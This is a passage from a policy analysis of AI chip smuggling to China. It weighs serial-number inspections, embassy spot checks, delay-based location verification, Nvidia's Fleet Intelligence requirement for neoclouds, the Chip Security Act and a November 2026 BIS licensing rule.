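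Checking labels also works only if each label is on the chip it identifies. Suppose 37 per cent of the chips are gone but the company has convincing replicas of nine-tenths of them. Only 3.7 per cent will then appear missing to an inspector who reads labels, and ten checks will miss the problem about 69 per cent of the time. If there is a replica for every missing chip, as prosecutors allege at Company-1's warehouses, more checks of the same kind will not help.

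Finding a gap also takes far fewer checks than measuring it. Ten checks are enough to start an investigation but not to correct a national count. If four of ten chips were absent, the true share of absent chips could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. To estimate a share of about 37 per cent to within one percentage point, inspectors would need to check roughly 9,000 chips.

Serial-number checks also cannot reveal China's surplus chips. By the median estimate, China's count is about 37 per cent too low, but every chip on its list could still be in its listed location. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

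To find unlisted chips, inspectors would have to sample buildings instead. If a country had 5,000 buildings that could house AI servers, and 275 of them each held a hidden lot of 2,400 H100e, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one lot in 53 random visits. Finding one lot might prove a violation, but it would locate only 2,400 of the 660,000 hidden H100e. To find every lot, inspectors might have to visit all 5,000 buildings.

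### Checking more than the label

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether equipment works, look for signs of replaced labels, and compare the names of the people they meet against a list supplied beforehand. Comparing names might have exposed Sun, who allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant. Inspectors could get stronger evidence through attestation, a cryptographic check of a running chip's identity.

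Video inspections cost less because nobody has to travel. An auditor can direct a worker with a camera to a randomly chosen rack and ask for a server to be opened. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks below site visits, partly because AI can now generate a convincing live video of a data centre that does not exist.

They also propose that BIS choose chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where staff would check and return them. If 37 per cent of a company's chips had gone to China and BIS requested ten, there would be about a 1 per cent chance that the company still had all ten.

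This would barely disturb honest owners. Staff at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 A100s and H100s each year because of faults. At that rate, a company with 136,000 chips would already replace about 600 a year, so ten more would hardly matter.

A smuggler could try to fly a requested chip back from China in time, but would first have to find the customer who had it and interrupt their work. Sending a replica or another chip with a false serial number would be easier. Embassy staff would therefore need equipment and training to test the chips, and a registry of each chip's serial number and owner. Under a treaty, the chips would also have to go to a neutral place, since China would be unlikely to accept an American embassy as the inspector.

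### Measuring distance by delay

Inspectors could monitor new chips continuously without visiting them. In delay-based location verification, a trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends a message to a chip and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, so another machine can't easily answer for it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that satellite positioning would not work as well, because the signals are too weak inside data centres and are easy to fake.

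The method works because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres and cannot be in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

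A slow reply does not prove that a chip has left Malaysia, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can also cause delay. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could lengthen the route to obscure a chip's location, or use fast private cables to make it seem nearer. The private cables would work only if inspectors based their limits on ordinary, slower connections, because no signal can travel faster than light. An attacker who took over a landmark server could report false times.

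Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but perhaps not Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor across the strait, so chip counts for Singapore and Malaysia would still need other evidence.

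The larger weakness is that a chip can respond only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. A server on a ship or in a warehouse doesn't respond, and neither does one that a smuggler has unplugged and sent to China. Company-1's supposed servers were in warehouses, where the lack of a response would have seemed normal. Regulators would need to set a deadline for each new chip's first response and treat a missed deadline as grounds for an inspection.

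The system would be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, estimates that setting up a software-only version and maintaining it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald allow another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. Even the top of that range would buy only about 350 H100s at the price Earthmade paid.

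### Which chips could answer

Engineers have already demonstrated a simple version of delay checks on H100s, so at least some older chips could support them after a software update. Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence, a free program that data centres install to monitor their chips. Nvidia's introduction to it lists support for Hopper (the generation that includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but attestation doesn't work on Hopper. The A100 belongs to an earlier generation that isn't listed.

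Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Blackwells made up around 30 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's program could attest to the identity of these chips if their owners installed it, but the owners are unlikely to do so.

It could still help correct the counts of transit countries. If Nvidia asked every recorded owner of B200s in Malaysia to connect them, the chips that never connected would give inspectors a list to check. Some would be broken or in storage. The rest might need to be subtracted from Malaysia's count, although their failure to connect would not show that they were in China.

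### Nvidia's requirement for cloud companies

Nvidia started with an optional tool. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the company had privately demonstrated a software update that could show which country a chip was in. Infobae reports that Nvidia publicly presented Fleet Intelligence in December 2025.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia said the aim was to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers will be able to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them.

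The announcement covers fewer chips than it might seem to. Voltgrid News reports that Fleet Intelligence runs on more than 100,000 chips, a figure from Nvidia that no outsider has checked. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or which chips it covers, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

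It is also unclear how the tool establishes location. The Standard describes measurements of communication delay. Nvidia's introduction explains how the program checks a chip's identity and firmware, but for location it mentions only groups of machines enrolled at the same site. If operators report the site's address themselves, a dishonest operator could give a false one for a genuine chip. BIS would need to know which method produced a recorded location before relying on it.

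The requirement would probably have applied to a buyer like Megaspeed, which rented out capacity. It might not have covered a shell buyer that posed as a property company or an ordinary business, because such a buyer might not count as a neocloud. A smuggler who never switched the servers on would not have installed anything.

### The Chip Security Act

A law could extend location checks beyond Nvidia's chosen customers. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Avellar and Grunewald report that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

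News reports from late 2026 disagree about whether the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill. On 11 November The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) said that it had. Two days later Infobae wrote that the Senate was still considering whether to do so, and on 3 December Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) also described the Act as under consideration. Some of the disagreement may come from the procedure, since a measure can be in the Senate's text while negotiators from both chambers are still deciding what to keep in the final bill.

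The most recent account, Eastland's Bloomberg report *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, relies on unnamed sources. It says that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to put the Act in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so in early December 2026 the Act was likely to become law.

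Its effect would depend on which mechanism the Commerce Department chose. Delay checks are one option, but Infobae reports that the text also allows site inspections and sworn statements by companies. A sworn statement would add little, because smugglers already sign false statements about end users.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the March text for requiring only "periodic" inspections, which a company could prepare for. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. In the Super Micro case, a camera allegedly recorded workers relabelling replicas the day before US officials arrived.

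The March text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, chips could leave the United States without a mechanism until the end of 2027. At the 2025 rate, smugglers would move another 480,000 H100e in that year.

The duty applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. It would affect a chip already in Malaysia only if the owner sold or moved it and obeyed the law. It would not affect a chip already in China, and nobody could switch that chip off even if inspectors found it. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page in favour of the bill, says the bill explicitly does not require a kill switch.

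In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip makers, called the tracking requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds is better evidence that at least some form of tracking is practical.

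### The rule of November 2026

A new rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) creates more records without relying on the chips themselves. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. A Malaysian reseller who sells H100s to a Malaysian data centre now needs a US licence, so BIS should learn about a resale that an American exporter might never have seen.

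Sales to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence, but the seller must report them monthly. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any other end users, the product, its Total Processing Performance, the quantity and the date.

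These reports would make it easy to count chips. If an American cloud company received 100 eight-chip H100 servers in Malaysia, the report would show the model, country and quantity, and an auditor could convert them to 800 H100e. But the listed fields do not include serial numbers, so an inspector who found an H100 in Shanghai could not match it to a monthly report without also checking the seller's files.

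Like BIS's older files, the reports describe transactions, not what is at a site today. If a thief sent the servers to China, the last report would still list them as being in Malaysia. Malaysia's export permits have the same gap.

BIS will know less about current chip stocks in one respect, because the rule abolished the Validated End User scheme for data centres and ended its duty to keep inventory logs. BIS could require inventories as a condition of individual licences, but no general duty has replaced the old one.

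The rule's section on rented capacity may produce a partial record of chips already installed. Any data centre that was providing significant computing capacity (the threshold is 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s) to companies headquartered in China before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Applicants will probably have to describe equipment they bought years ago, which would help auditors check old sales. A data centre whose servers had secretly gone to China would have a strong reason not to apply.

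Exporters now also have to ask data centres about their customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the government will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. This gives sellers a strong reason to collect better information. The rule would have been less effective at Super Micro, where insiders allegedly helped write the answers.

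A&O Shearman notes that shipments already on their way could arrive without a new licence for another 30 days. BIS released the rule only three days before it took effect, so smugglers had little chance to rush large orders through. Buyers in spring 2025, by contrast, had months of warning before the expected licence requirement for Thailand.

### BIS's resources and new routes

The new licences and reports help only if somebody checks them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, who says BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after export. Avellar and Grunewald blame a small budget and outdated technology. They expect the agency to remain underfunded even if Congress grants the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for it for the 2027 fiscal year.

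BIS must also spend its money on much more than AI chips. It now has to judge licence applications for five more countries case by case and receive monthly reports about the exempt sales. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an online system that would use language models to compare documents, and private auditors accredited by BIS to carry out inspections. No such accreditation exists yet. The auditors would need protection from pressure by the companies paying them, since one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

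Automatic location checks would let BIS reserve its inspectors for chips that do not respond. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips failed to respond by a deadline, BIS would have 1,000 to investigate instead of 100,000. That is still a lot, but those chips would probably be concentrated at a few buyers.

Smugglers can also move to countries outside the rule. It does not cover Japan. It also does not cover Vietnam or India, where C4ADS has already traced shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and other measures against governments that tolerate evasion. But officials would first have to notice the new route. Known shipments typically took about 11 months to become public, long enough for a group to move thousands of chips through a new country and close its company there.

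Smugglers could also exploit the exception for American companies. An American shell buyer like Janford Realtor could claim to be setting up a data centre in Malaysia and receive its chips there without a licence. The seller's monthly report would name the buyer and its parent, but even accurate names could leave the customer in China hidden. BIS could catch this by checking whether the buyer had a site with enough power, or by requiring its chips to respond to a landmark server soon after delivery.
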